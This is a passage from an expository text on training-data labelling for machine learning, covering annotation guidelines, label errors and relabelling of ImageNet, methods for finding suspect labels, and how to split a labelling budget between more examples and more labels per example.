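If the specification asks for 2,000 low-sun images out of 10,000, for instance, a set with 1,900 of them passes. The paper doesn't state whether the 10% tolerance applies to the number of images specified for the range or to the whole dataset. The first reading allows between 1,800 and 2,200 low-sun images, and the second between 1,000 and 3,000.

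The check takes little work to repeat each time the dataset grows if the cameras recorded the time and position. Without those records, somebody has to go through the images one by one, as with the pushed bicycles. Picard and colleagues therefore want the verification plan finished before anyone collects an image.

A dataset could pass the sun check with every signal labelled wrongly, since the program doesn't check the labels. They need a separate validation procedure, and where a program can't carry it out, the plan has to specify how many examples an inspector will check, what skills the inspector needs and what result counts as a failure. Picard and colleagues give no worked example of such a manual check. They illustrate the method on the part of the problem that is easiest to automate, and checking hand-made labels is harder to automate.

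### Can a guideline be both concise and complete?

All these remedies rely on writing more down. The data scientist who gave the threefold estimate doubted that this could work, arguing that a guideline can't cover every detail and still be very concise. In the same interviews, a perception expert said annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand the instructions, and a quality expert found that each attempt to define edge cases uncovered more exceptions.

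DARS partly solves this problem because its rules are short and separate. An annotation tool could show the rule about hidden pedestrians, for example, only when it is relevant, so the guideline can be long while each annotator reads little at a time. But separate rules can interact. Three rules apply to a person in a wheelchair who is half hidden by a van and reflected in a shop window, and the annotator has to notice all of them. A guideline with 60 rules has 1,770 pairs that could conflict. Peng and colleagues expect the links back to the card to expose contradictions, but someone still has to look for them.

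A more promising answer is to accept a weaker kind of completeness, in which the guideline includes a rule for cases it doesn't list. Cityscapes annotators could mark an unclear region as "void", which excluded it from training. Under DARS, annotators flag an image that is too blurred for them to identify an object's class. Without such a rule, people guess, and one practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues wondered whether a wrong label might do more harm than an admission of uncertainty.

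Flagging images also creates work, because someone has to review them. If the team drops them instead, the detector loses its hardest examples, as it did when Schwirten and colleagues removed ambiguous objects.

The guideline will therefore change during the project, and the team needs to know which labels predate each change. DARS requires every batch to carry the version number of its labelling rules. If version 1.3 adds a rule for trams, the team can search only the earlier batches. One interviewee's team had no such record and couldn't tell which version of its annotations had caused which problem.

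## ImageNet and the limits of one label per image

ImageNet is the photograph collection on which image-recognition researchers competed in the 2010s. Annotators of road scenes may have to work through a long guideline, but the crowd workers who labelled ImageNet got a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and only had to say whether each picture contained the object. That question was cheap enough to ask millions of times, and it also determined much about the dataset that its makers hadn't set out to decide.

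### From a dictionary to 14 million photographs

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers built the collection. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For each class they queried several image search engines with its synonyms, sometimes adding a word from the class above it. For whippets they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each picture's proposed label was the class whose query had found it.

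Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then confirmed or rejected that label. They were shown candidate pictures for one class and picked out those that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several workers judged each picture independently. The number of votes depended on the class, so a picture labelled "Burmese cat" might need five votes, and one labelled "cat" far fewer. For each class, the makers first collected at least ten votes on each picture in a sample and worked out how likely a picture was to contain the object, given its pattern of votes. For the remaining pictures, they kept collecting votes until that likelihood passed a threshold.

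By August 2014 ImageNet contained 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 classes. The annual contest used 1,000 of the classes and, from 2012 on, about 1.28 million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers commonly test their models on the validation set.

If each accepted picture took three votes at two seconds each (both figures are assumptions), the accepted pictures took nearly 24,000 hours to label. Workers also had to look at the rejected ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, classes this labour as "ghost work", a term from the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri.

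ImageNet's makers thought its labels were very accurate. Independent checkers went through 80 classes of mammals and vehicles and found 99.7% of the labels correct. The makers also checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures and found five errors. Later studies found that between 6% and 20% of the validation labels had something wrong with them. Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked, since a checker who sees a plausible picture next to a proposed class, with no alternatives in view, has little reason to reject it.

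### What the format decided

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and kept WordNet's distinctions between word meanings. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the ImageNet contest has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. WordNet also has many words for people, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) lists 1,593 of the "person" classes in the larger ImageNet collection as offensive and 1,239 as safe. Few people writing a list of classes from scratch would have included the offensive ones.

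In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the contest's classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. That brought the number of breeds to 120, including 24 kinds of terrier. Most crowd workers can't tell all these terriers apart. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, the workers would probably have confirmed it, however many of them voted. The labels for these classes therefore depend mainly on how accurate the search results were.

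The ImageNet contest allowed only one class per picture. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard on it shows objects from four ImageNet classes. Its label was whichever class had been used as the search query to find it, and nobody had to judge which object was most prominent.

ImageNet's makers did write a firm rule for one group of labels, the boxes that workers drew around objects in some of the pictures. The boxes had to enclose only the visible parts of the objects. Russakovsky and colleagues considered having annotators estimate the hidden parts, as the DARS rule for half-hidden pedestrians requires, but rejected the idea because annotators would disagree about where a hidden leg was.

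### Asking people to choose

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how much the labels depended on the question workers were originally asked. They took ten validation pictures from each class, 10,000 in all. For each picture, they combined the ImageNet label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. Workers then judged each label separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers confirmed another class at least as often as the ImageNet label. Even when a picture seemed to show a single object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten classes.

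New workers then saw the most popular candidate labels side by side, chose one for each distinct object, and identified the main object. These workers had no more expertise than the first group, but their answers were much less scattered, so part of the confusion came from the form of the question.

More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these 2,156 pictures, most workers named a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. For example, they might see mainly a military uniform in a picture labeled "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet.

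Some classes overlapped so much that the pictures gave no basis for choosing between them. The original workers received overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and the contest also separates "rifle" from "assault rifle". On the worst of these pairs, none of the models that Tsipras and colleagues examined did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

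### Relabelling the whole validation set

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) covered all 50,000 validation pictures. They also used models to propose labels, starting with 19 models. Five computer-vision experts labelled 256 pictures as a reference standard, which the team used to find six models whose proposals still included 97% of the right labels. Using only these six cut the average number of proposals per picture from 13 to 7.4.

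If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without asking anyone. For each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, five crowd workers judged up to eight labels at a time, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. The team combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates each worker's error rate and gives the more reliable workers more weight. For animals, it added the original label as a sixth vote, because the original pictures often came from specialist websites. The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The other 3,163 pictures have no label.

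Under ReaL, a model's answer is right if it matches any of the picture's labels. The original ImageNet labels, scored as if they were a model's answers, get 90.0%. Two of the models tested, Noisy Student and BiT-L, got about 90.5%, so by this measure their answers were slightly more accurate than the original labels, which researchers were still using to grade models.

If all the models had learned the same mistake from the training data, though, they would agree with a wrong label, and the shortcut for unanimous models would leave it unchecked.

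### How a model finds suspect labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model's predictions to decide which labels people should check. The method, confident learning, works as follows:

1. A model that has not trained on the pictures in question gives each picture a probability for every class. For ImageNet this was a ResNet-50.
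2. The method compares these probabilities with the given labels and estimates a table of how often each true class ends up under each label, such as tigers labelled "cheetah".
3. The entries where the label and the true class differ add up to the estimated share of errors. If that share is 6% in a set of 1,000 pictures, the method will flag 60.
4. For each picture it takes the probability of the given label and subtracts the highest probability of any other class. It flags the 60 pictures with the lowest results.

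Suppose two pictures are labelled "tiger". The model gives the first a 5% chance of being a tiger and a 90% chance of being a cheetah, so its score is −0.85. It gives the second 40% and 45%, so its score is −0.05. The first label is more suspect. The method assumes that mistakes depend on the class and not on the individual picture. This is a simplification, because a blurred picture of a tiger is easier to mislabel than a sharp one.

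Because a flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged picture. They saw examples of the given class and of the class the model preferred, and said whether the picture showed the first, the second, both or neither. Of 5,440 flagged ImageNet labels, they kept 2,524 and counted 2,916 as errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. In 1,428 of these cases, a majority chose the model's class. In 597, a majority saw both classes, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong. In 293, a majority saw neither, and in the other 598 there was no majority. Across ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio, the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

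Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged. They spent 67 seconds on each judgement, compared with the workers' five, and discussed the 23% of pictures they initially disagreed on. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged labels, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that nearly 20% of the validation labels have some fault. More than half of the problems in the unflagged group were pictures where both labels fitted. Excluding such pictures from the experts' figures gives an estimate that roughly 9% of the labels are plainly wrong.

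At five seconds per vote, checking the flagged pictures took about 38 hours. Collecting five votes on every validation picture would have taken about 350 hours, and a single pass by experts would have taken more than 930. The filter saved about nine-tenths of the crowd's work, but if the experts' rate of faulty labels holds for the whole set, it found fewer than a third of them. It is useful when the budget is small, but it misses too many faulty labels to be a good way to certify a dataset.

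### Errors in the test labels

A wrong label in a test set distorts a model's score without changing the model. If a photo of a cheetah is labeled "tiger", a model is marked wrong for answering "cheetah" and right for answering "tiger".

These scores mattered because the field used the contest to measure progress, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. It reached 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Entrants could submit five guesses per picture, a rule meant to allow for pictures with several objects.

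Most research papers now report accuracy on a single guess, which makes no allowance for pictures with several objects. Tsipras and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on such pictures, and that nearly all of this drop disappeared when any object in the picture counted as a right answer.

Beyer and colleagues found that as models got stronger, gains on the original labels came with smaller gains on ReaL, a better set of labels. An extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Researchers were still improving the stronger models, but about half of each reported gain didn't carry over to ReaL.

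Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the original and the corrected ImageNet labels and found their order largely unchanged. But the order changed drastically on the 1,428 pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. There, NASNet fell from first place to 29th when the corrected labels replaced the originals, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if about 9% of the test labels had errors of this kind, compared with 2.9% in ImageNet.

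They suggest that larger models fit the labellers' mistakes more closely. They may well be right, but the comparison favours some models. The pictures were ones where a ResNet-50's prediction differed from the original label, and the corrected label was always that prediction. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second, and a similar network such as ResNet-18 would probably benefit in the same way.

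### Errors in the training labels

A wrong label in the training set changes what the model learns. ImageNet's training and validation labels came from the same procedure, so a model can learn a bias of the search engine or the crowd workers from the training set and score higher on the validation set by reproducing it. The KITTI detectors benefited similarly from learning that dataset's convention about which objects to leave out.

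According to the ReaL labels, pictures that ImageNet labels "desktop computer" usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label on 29.9% of these pictures. Noisy Student matched it on 71.1%. It must have used some clue in the picture about which search query had found it, perhaps the way people frame a photograph they plan to call "desktop computer". The same happened with the helmets and uniforms. Even where most people named a different main object, the models that Tsipras and colleagues tested predicted the ImageNet label much more often than chance.

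To test whether cleaner training labels help, Beyer and colleagues split the training set into ten parts. They trained BiT-L on nine parts and used it to predict the labels of the tenth, repeating this until every picture had a prediction. They then removed all pictures whose label did not match the prediction, about 10% of the total, and trained new networks on the rest.

Cleaning the training set raised the ReaL accuracy of a ResNet-50 only slightly after 90 passes through the data, from 82.5% to 82.8%. After 900 passes, accuracy was 81.6% with the original training set and 83.3% with the cleaned one. Also letting the network assign several classes to one picture raised accuracy to 84.1%. These results fit the idea that a network first learns the common patterns and then, given enough time, memorises individual mistakes.

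However, some of the gain may come from BiT-L's training on data outside ImageNet, because its selection of pictures passed on some of that knowledge. BiT-L will also have removed some correctly labelled pictures that were hard for it to classify, and it couldn't catch mistakes that it had learned.

### The relabelling of 2026

Six years later, the validation labels still needed repair. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures from scratch with seven annotators they had trained. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that annotators could keep in mind which ones were likely to be confused. The annotators looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a definition to match them. These definitions often differed from the dictionary's. The "tiger cat" class, for instance, contained striped house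 cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

The annotators then drew a box around each object they noticed, with suggestions from image models on the screen. In a second pass, still under way when the paper appeared, they saw suggestions from language models that also accept images. In an earlier trial on difficult pictures, the annotators had accepted suggestions from one such model, GPT-4o, in full or in part about half the time and judged the model wrong the other half.

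The team had to revise its rules repeatedly, although it had expected to write a reliable guideline in advance because earlier studies had described ImageNet's faults. At first, annotators had to mark every visible object, but the labels then depended on how far each annotator zoomed in. The team therefore limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. It also had to add rules for toy guns and faces in mirrors.

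The new labels, called ReImageNet, mark several classes in 33.3% of the pictures. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, because 8.3% of the pictures show a different ImageNet class instead and 3.8% show no ImageNet class.

| Relabelling | Pictures people checked | Annotators | Original labels with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 | Crowd workers, five per task | 10% of the pictures that kept a label |
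| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd check | 5,440 | Crowd workers, five per picture | 5.8%, including incomplete labels |
| Northcutt and colleagues, expert review | 1,934 | Experts, at least two per picture | About 20%, including incomplete labels |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Seven trained annotators | About 12% |

The corrections helped some models much more than others. On pictures with at least one valid class, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a specialised classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91.4%, so its lead shrank from about 19 points to 14.

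There are 4,150 pictures that show an ImageNet class other than the one in the original label. The published accuracy figures imply that EVA-02 repeated the original label on at least a third of them and gave a correct one on about another third. With 1,000 classes to choose from, it is very unlikely to have matched so many wrong labels by chance. Some of the original labels may be right, though, because Volkov's annotators weren't wildlife experts. A picture of a snake from a specialist website, for example, may have had a better label than they could give it.

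Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model suggestions may also have influenced the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues measured such an effect on annotators of street and kitchen scenes. If it occurred here, the measured gains of the general-purpose models are somewhat too high.

Guo's audit, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), shows that the reference standard is itself unsettled, since ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the pictures. Guo also examined the common practice of building a harder test from the pictures that current models get wrong. All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 validation pictures. By ReImageNet's labels, 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a harder test is meant to collect.

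The same problem affects published test sets. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored the models on this part of the test with corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by about one point and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. As in Northcutt's comparison, the ranking changed little even though many labels were wrong.

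Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, cannot yet replace people in checking these labels. ImageNet-A is another test set built from images that models misclassified. One person who labelled images from it without seeing the official labels estimated that 10% of the official labels were wrong. Two vision-language models that Guo used as judges found only 4% wrong and missed most of the errors that the person had found.

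Despite this work, Volkov and colleagues report that most researchers still use the labels from 2012. One drawback of switching is that a score that accepts any of several labels can't be compared directly with a decade of results that accepted only one. To keep a link with the old results, the team also cropped pictures to areas containing exactly one labelled object, so that each crop has a single right answer. The team relabelled only the validation set and makes no claims about the 1.28 million training labels. At the experts' pace of 67 seconds per image, one person would need nearly 24,000 hours to check those.

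## One label or several under a fixed budget

ImageNet's makers paid for several votes on every picture. For the same money, they could have bought one vote each on several times as many pictures. Any team with a fixed labelling budget has to make this choice, and some can also buy a large batch of cheap labels and a small batch of expensive ones. In the earlier cost formula, n × (e + k × c), the team divides its money between n, the number of examples, and k, the number of labels on each. The best split depends mostly on how often annotators are wrong and how much each example costs to obtain.

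### What a noisy label is worth

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when some of the labels are wrong. Their model has two classes, and each label is wrong with probability r, independently of the others. The learner has a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Suppose r is 20%. The correct rule then disagrees with about 20% of the labels, namely the wrong ones. A bad rule that misclassifies 10% of the examples disagrees with the right labels on that tenth and with the wrong labels on the other nine-tenths, which makes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. With clean labels the bad rule would have stood out by ten percentage points, but now it stands out by only six. In general, errors shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2r. As in an opinion poll, the sample needed to detect a gap grows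 with one over the square of the gap, so:

examples needed grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2r)²

At 20% errors, each label is worth 0.36 of a clean one, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples. At 40% errors, it needs 25 times as many. At 50%, the labels are random, so adding more of them doesn't help.

The figure of 0.36 overstates the value of noisy labels relative to perfect ones, because when labels are known to be perfect, a learner can discard a rule the first time it disagrees with a label. Suppose a learner must choose among 1,000 rules, with 98% confidence that the chosen rule is wrong at most 10% of the time. By the bounds in the paper, about 110 perfect labels are enough, compared with 3,600 labels with 10% errors or 6,400 with 20%. The formula is therefore better for comparing noisy labels with each other than with perfect ones.

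### When a second and third label pay

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three will be right on 51.2% of the examples and exactly two on another 38.4%, so a majority vote will be right on 89.6%. By the formula, a label with a 10.4% chance of error is worth about 0.63 of a clean one. If the same annotators had each labelled a different example, their three labels would have been worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 clean labels. When examples are free, it is therefore much better to label each one only once.

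Examples usually cost something, though. One label per example costs e + c and three cost e + 3c, so the two plans give equal value when

0.36 / (e + c) = 0.63 / (e + 3c)

This works out at e ≈ 1.7c. Once obtaining an example costs more than about 1.7 labels, three labels are the better buy. The break-even price depends heavily on how good the annotators are:

| One label is right | Worth of one label | Majority of three is right | Worth of the majority | Three labels win if an example costs more than |
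|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 64.8% | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 0.16 | 78.4% | 0.32 | 1.0 labels |
| 80% | 0.36 | 89.6% | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 90% | 0.64 | 97.2% | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |

At the invented prices used earlier, €0.50 per image and €0.10 per label, and with annotators who are right 80% of the time, €6,000 buys 10,000 images with one label each, worth 3,600 clean labels. It could instead buy 7,500 images with three labels each, combined by majority vote and worth about 4,700 clean labels. Five labels per image would be about as good as three. But a carmaker with years of recorded film pays almost nothing for another frame. If the images are free, the same €6,000 buys either one label each for 60,000 images, worth 21,600 clean labels, or three labels each for 20,000 images, worth about 12,500.

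According to Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar's *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (2017), Sheng and colleagues showed in 2008 that the value of repeated labelling depends on the relative cost of an example and a label. In 2014 Ipeirotis and colleagues, including Sheng, added that it helps only when the annotators' accuracy is below some threshold.

### Errors that votes don't remove

All of this assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose they are still right 80% of the time, but half of their errors come from a rule in the guideline they have all misread. They are all wrong on the same 10% of the examples, and each makes random slips on about 11% of the rest. A majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time instead of 89.6%, and even a hundred votes per example couldn't raise this above 90%. An expert who settles disagreements wouldn't correct the shared errors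 either, because the annotators agree on those examples.

Losing a few points of accuracy is a smaller problem than learning the wrong rule. The misreading is now the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, as it was when everyone labelled pushed bicycles as cyclists, so a larger dataset makes the model more certain to learn it.

Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary picks the errors. In 1987 Kearns and Li showed that if an adversary controls 5% of the examples, then for a very wide range of rule types no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. Random errors in 40% of the labels only multiply the number of examples needed by 25. A misread guideline also concentrates errors where they do the most harm, though not deliberately.

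Hard examples cause a milder version of this problem. All three annotators may mislabel a blurred pedestrian at dusk, for example. Their errors tend to fall on the same images, so the majority is right less often than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that all annotators are equally good, which is rarely true on a crowdsourcing platform.

### Estimating who is right and how often

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together, although neither is known at the start. It works as follows:

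1. Take the majority vote on each example as a first guess at its true class.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses and draw up a table for that annotator. The table gives, for example, the share of apparent cyclists that this annotator labelled "pedestrian". Also count how common each class is.
3. For each example, take each possible class in turn. Multiply the frequency of the class by the chance that these annotators would give these labels if it were the true class. Scale the results so that they add up to one.
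4. Use these probabilities as the new guesses and go back to step 2. Stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the tables show that Anna is right 95% of the time and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, whichever class is the true one. For one image, Anna answers "pedestrian" and the other two answer "no pedestrian". A majority vote gives "no pedestrian". In step 3, "pedestrian" gets 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and "no pedestrian" gets 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 (the equal frequencies cancel out). The probability of a pedestrian is therefore 0.152/0.170, or about 89%, which favors Anna's answer over the majority's.

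The method keeps a separate table for each annotator, so it can correct a bad habit that only one of them has. If Carl labels most cyclists as pedestrians and the others don't, his table will show it, and his "pedestrian" votes will count for less. If all the annotators do this, the first guesses already contain the mistake, and the method rates everyone as accurate. Like confident learning, it also makes the simplifying assumption that mistakes depend only on the class.

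Beyer and colleagues used a method of this kind to combine the crowd's votes on ImageNet. The method works best with many votes per example, but Khetan and colleagues point out that teams rarely collect more than three to five, and that the gain over a majority vote is then too small to interest most practitioners. With only one label per example, the method fails, because that label is also the majority vote and every annotator therefore appears to make no mistakes.

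### Using the model to check single labels

Khetan and colleagues got round this by using the model in place of the other annotators. They first train a network on the raw labels, then use its predictions instead of the majority vote as the guess at the truth. They build each annotator's table by comparing the annotator's labels with these predictions. An annotator who answers at random will disagree with the network more often than a careful one. They then train the network again, weighting each possible answer by how far the annotator can be trusted. Two rounds were enough in their tests. However, each annotator must have labelled plenty of examples, and the network must not have memorised the wrong labels.

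They also derive a bound for two classes and a fixed number of annotations, under which one label per example is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The simpler calculation above had no such threshold, since single labels were best in every row of the table when examples were free. Errors count more heavily in the newer bound, where the number of examples for single labels grows with the fourth power of 1 / (1 − 2r) instead of the square. One label and three labels per example are roughly equal at 82.5% accuracy under this bound.

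An annotator who is right 80% of the time falls just short of that, so the newer bound supports three labels per example where the older one supports one. Both bounds give a number of examples that is sure to be enough, but a real network may need far fewer, so the bounds alone can't determine which choice is better.

In the experiments, one label per image was best at much lower annotator accuracy. Khetan and colleagues simulated annotators for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. About a fifth of the annotators were always right and the rest guessed at random, so only about 28% of labels were right. With the total number of annotations fixed, their method did best with one label on as many images as possible. But the standard Dawid-Skene approach improved when they increased the labels per image from one to five, even though this left only a fifth as many images. The best number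 of labels per image can therefore depend on the training method as well as on the annotators.

Random guessers are easy to detect, so the simulation may favour the new method. The group therefore also used the original crowd answers behind COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. About nine workers per image had marked which of 80 kinds of object they saw. With a total of 35,000 annotations, single labels again did better than several per image. When the group used all nine answers for every image, a majority vote gave an F1 score of 0.433, Dawid-Skene 0.447 and the new method 0.451. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account both missed objects and false alarms. A model trained on COCO's final labels scored 0.512. That model had an advantage because the test used the same final labels as its reference standard, but the gap suggests that many errors remained even with nine votes and clever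 weighting.

### Twelve thousand annotations, spent three ways

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared spending plans on four language tasks. Each plan used 12,000 annotations. The simplest plan was to collect one label for each of 12,000 examples. Another followed the classic practice of redundant labelling, for which the paper cites Snow and colleagues (2008) among others, and collected three labels for each of 4,000 examples.

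They propose buying one label for each of 10,000 examples, training a model on them, and using the model to find the 1,000 most suspicious labels. Money held back from the budget then pays for two more labels for each of these examples, and the majority label is kept. They tried four ways of picking suspicious labels, and the best was to choose the examples where the model's answer was furthest from the label. They measured this mismatch when the model's score on separate development data had stopped improving, before it could memorise the wrong labels.

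The scores below are averages over three models, or two for question answering.

| Use of the 12,000 annotations | Offensive language | Natural language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples with one label | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples with three labels | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 examples with one label, plus two more on 1,000 suspects | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

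Giving each example three labels did worse than giving each one label in all 11 pairings of model and task, as expected from the arithmetic, because the comparison treated examples as free. Chen and colleagues drew labels at random from datasets that already had several per example instead of hiring annotators, so the labeling errors are at least real.

The evidence for holding back part of the budget is weaker. Relabelling suspect examples beat the simplest plan by 0.1 to 0.7 points, while scores typically varied between training runs by about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. But this plan scored higher on all four tasks, and choosing the right examples clearly mattered. Relabelling 1,000 random examples instead made one of the models worse on every task than no relabelling. On the sentiment data, about 57% of the flagged labels differed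 from the reference standard. A later test suggested that Chen and colleagues should have held back more, labelling 8,000 examples at first and relabelling 2,000.

Twelve thousand is also small compared with the sentiment dataset alone, which has more than 94,000 training examples. A team that already has that many will gain less from each new one, and may get more from buying better labels.

### Labels that add more than a vote

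Some examples have no single right answer, so extra labels are not always further attempts at the same one. In one pair from the SNLI dataset, the premise is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose "entailment" and two chose "neutral", but 93 of the 100 people who judged the pair later chose "neutral". A single label, or even a majority of five, gives a poor idea of how people read such a pair.

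Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, proposed giving most examples one label and a few examples many labels. They compared two ways of using 150,000 labels on the MultiNLI version of this task. One put one label on each of 150,000 examples. The other put one label on each of 145,000 examples and ten labels on each of 500 more. They tested on examples with 100 labels each.

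Accuracy against the majority of those 100 labels rose from 57.8% to 64.6% when the model trained first on the single labels and then on the 500 examples. The model's estimate of how people would divide between the three answers also moved closer to the real split, with KL divergence (zero for a perfect match) falling from 0.57 to 0.22. When the researchers instead shuffled the 500 examples in with the rest, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

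The number of labels may explain less of these gains than it seems to. The 500 examples came from the same later collection as the test, with the same kind of sentences and the same group of annotators, whereas the 145,000 came from the original dataset. Finishing training on data that resemble the test would help even with fewer labels per example, and using five, ten or twenty labels per example made no meaningful difference. A fairer comparison used only 1,000 labels, either one on each of 1,000 examples or two on each of 500. Two labels per example did better by about one percentage point, or five or six of the 500 test examples. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that several labels per example will always be better.

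An extra label can also add another correct answer. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to list the types that fit a phrase. A festival, for example, might also be a "ritual" and a "ceremony". With 500 type labels in total, giving some phrases two types worked slightly better than giving 500 phrases one type each, with an F1 score of 16.8 out of 100 compared with 15.4.

The result was the opposite for search engines. Wang, Tang and colleagues trained a model to find passages that answer a query in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026). They used MS MARCO, a set of about 400,000 training queries from Bing, for which a language model had marked an average of 6.5 useful passages per query. They held the total number of marked passages fixed and varied how they spread them over the queries.

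| Queries used | Marked passages per query | Ranking score (MRR@10) | Share of relevant passages in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 29.8 | 93.6% |
| Half | 2 | 29.5 | 93.8% |
| A third | 3 | 27.8 | 93.7% |
| A quarter | 4 | 26.6 | 93.7% |

MRR@10 measures how near the top of the first ten results the first relevant passage appears, with a maximum of 100. It fell as the labels were concentrated on fewer queries, though halving the number of queries lowered it only slightly. The share of relevant passages found in the top 1,000 results hardly changed. Using every query with up to four passages each gave the best results, an MRR@10 of 30.6 and 94.8% of relevant passages in the top 1,000, but required several times as many labels.

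Wang and colleagues conclude that a team should cover more queries when labels are expensive, and add both queries and passages when a language model makes the labels cheaply. Their budget is rough, since it counts only the passages that the model marked as useful and leaves out the cost of reading the others. The model also listed the most useful passage first, so the second, third and fourth labels were weaker, which may account for part of the fall in the ranking score.

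### Cheap labels first, good labels after

A team that can buy labels of different quality has to decide how many of each to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice for language models that may have already learned the answers in pretraining. Fine-tuning such a model on a few hundred labelled questions serves mainly to get it to give those answers, which researchers call eliciting its knowledge.

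Mallen and Belrose used the correct answers from existing datasets, with two possible answers per question, as their good labels. Their weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, trained on 8,000 correct answers. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on good ones. They set the price of a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, where the dollar is a unit equal to the cost of one good label rather than a market price. They have in mind tasks such as finding security flaws in complex code, where a good label would cost hundreds of real dollars or more. They also tried other prices for the weak labels, and the overall pattern changed little.

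They found three kinds of budget:

- Up to about $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The budget would buy too few good labels to teach the model the task.
- Between about $256 and $512, a mixture was best. Weak labels taught the model most of what they could, and a smaller number of good ones then corrected it.
- From about $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels, because there were enough of them to train the model fully.

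The boundaries are approximate. In a comparison averaged over three of the tasks, the best mixtures were these:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The last column is measured in labels, not money. At $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, so more than half of the money still goes to good labels. At $1,025, nearly all of the money goes to good labels. But a variant of the method also reached 82% with 90% weak labels at that budget, so the exact mixture may not matter much.

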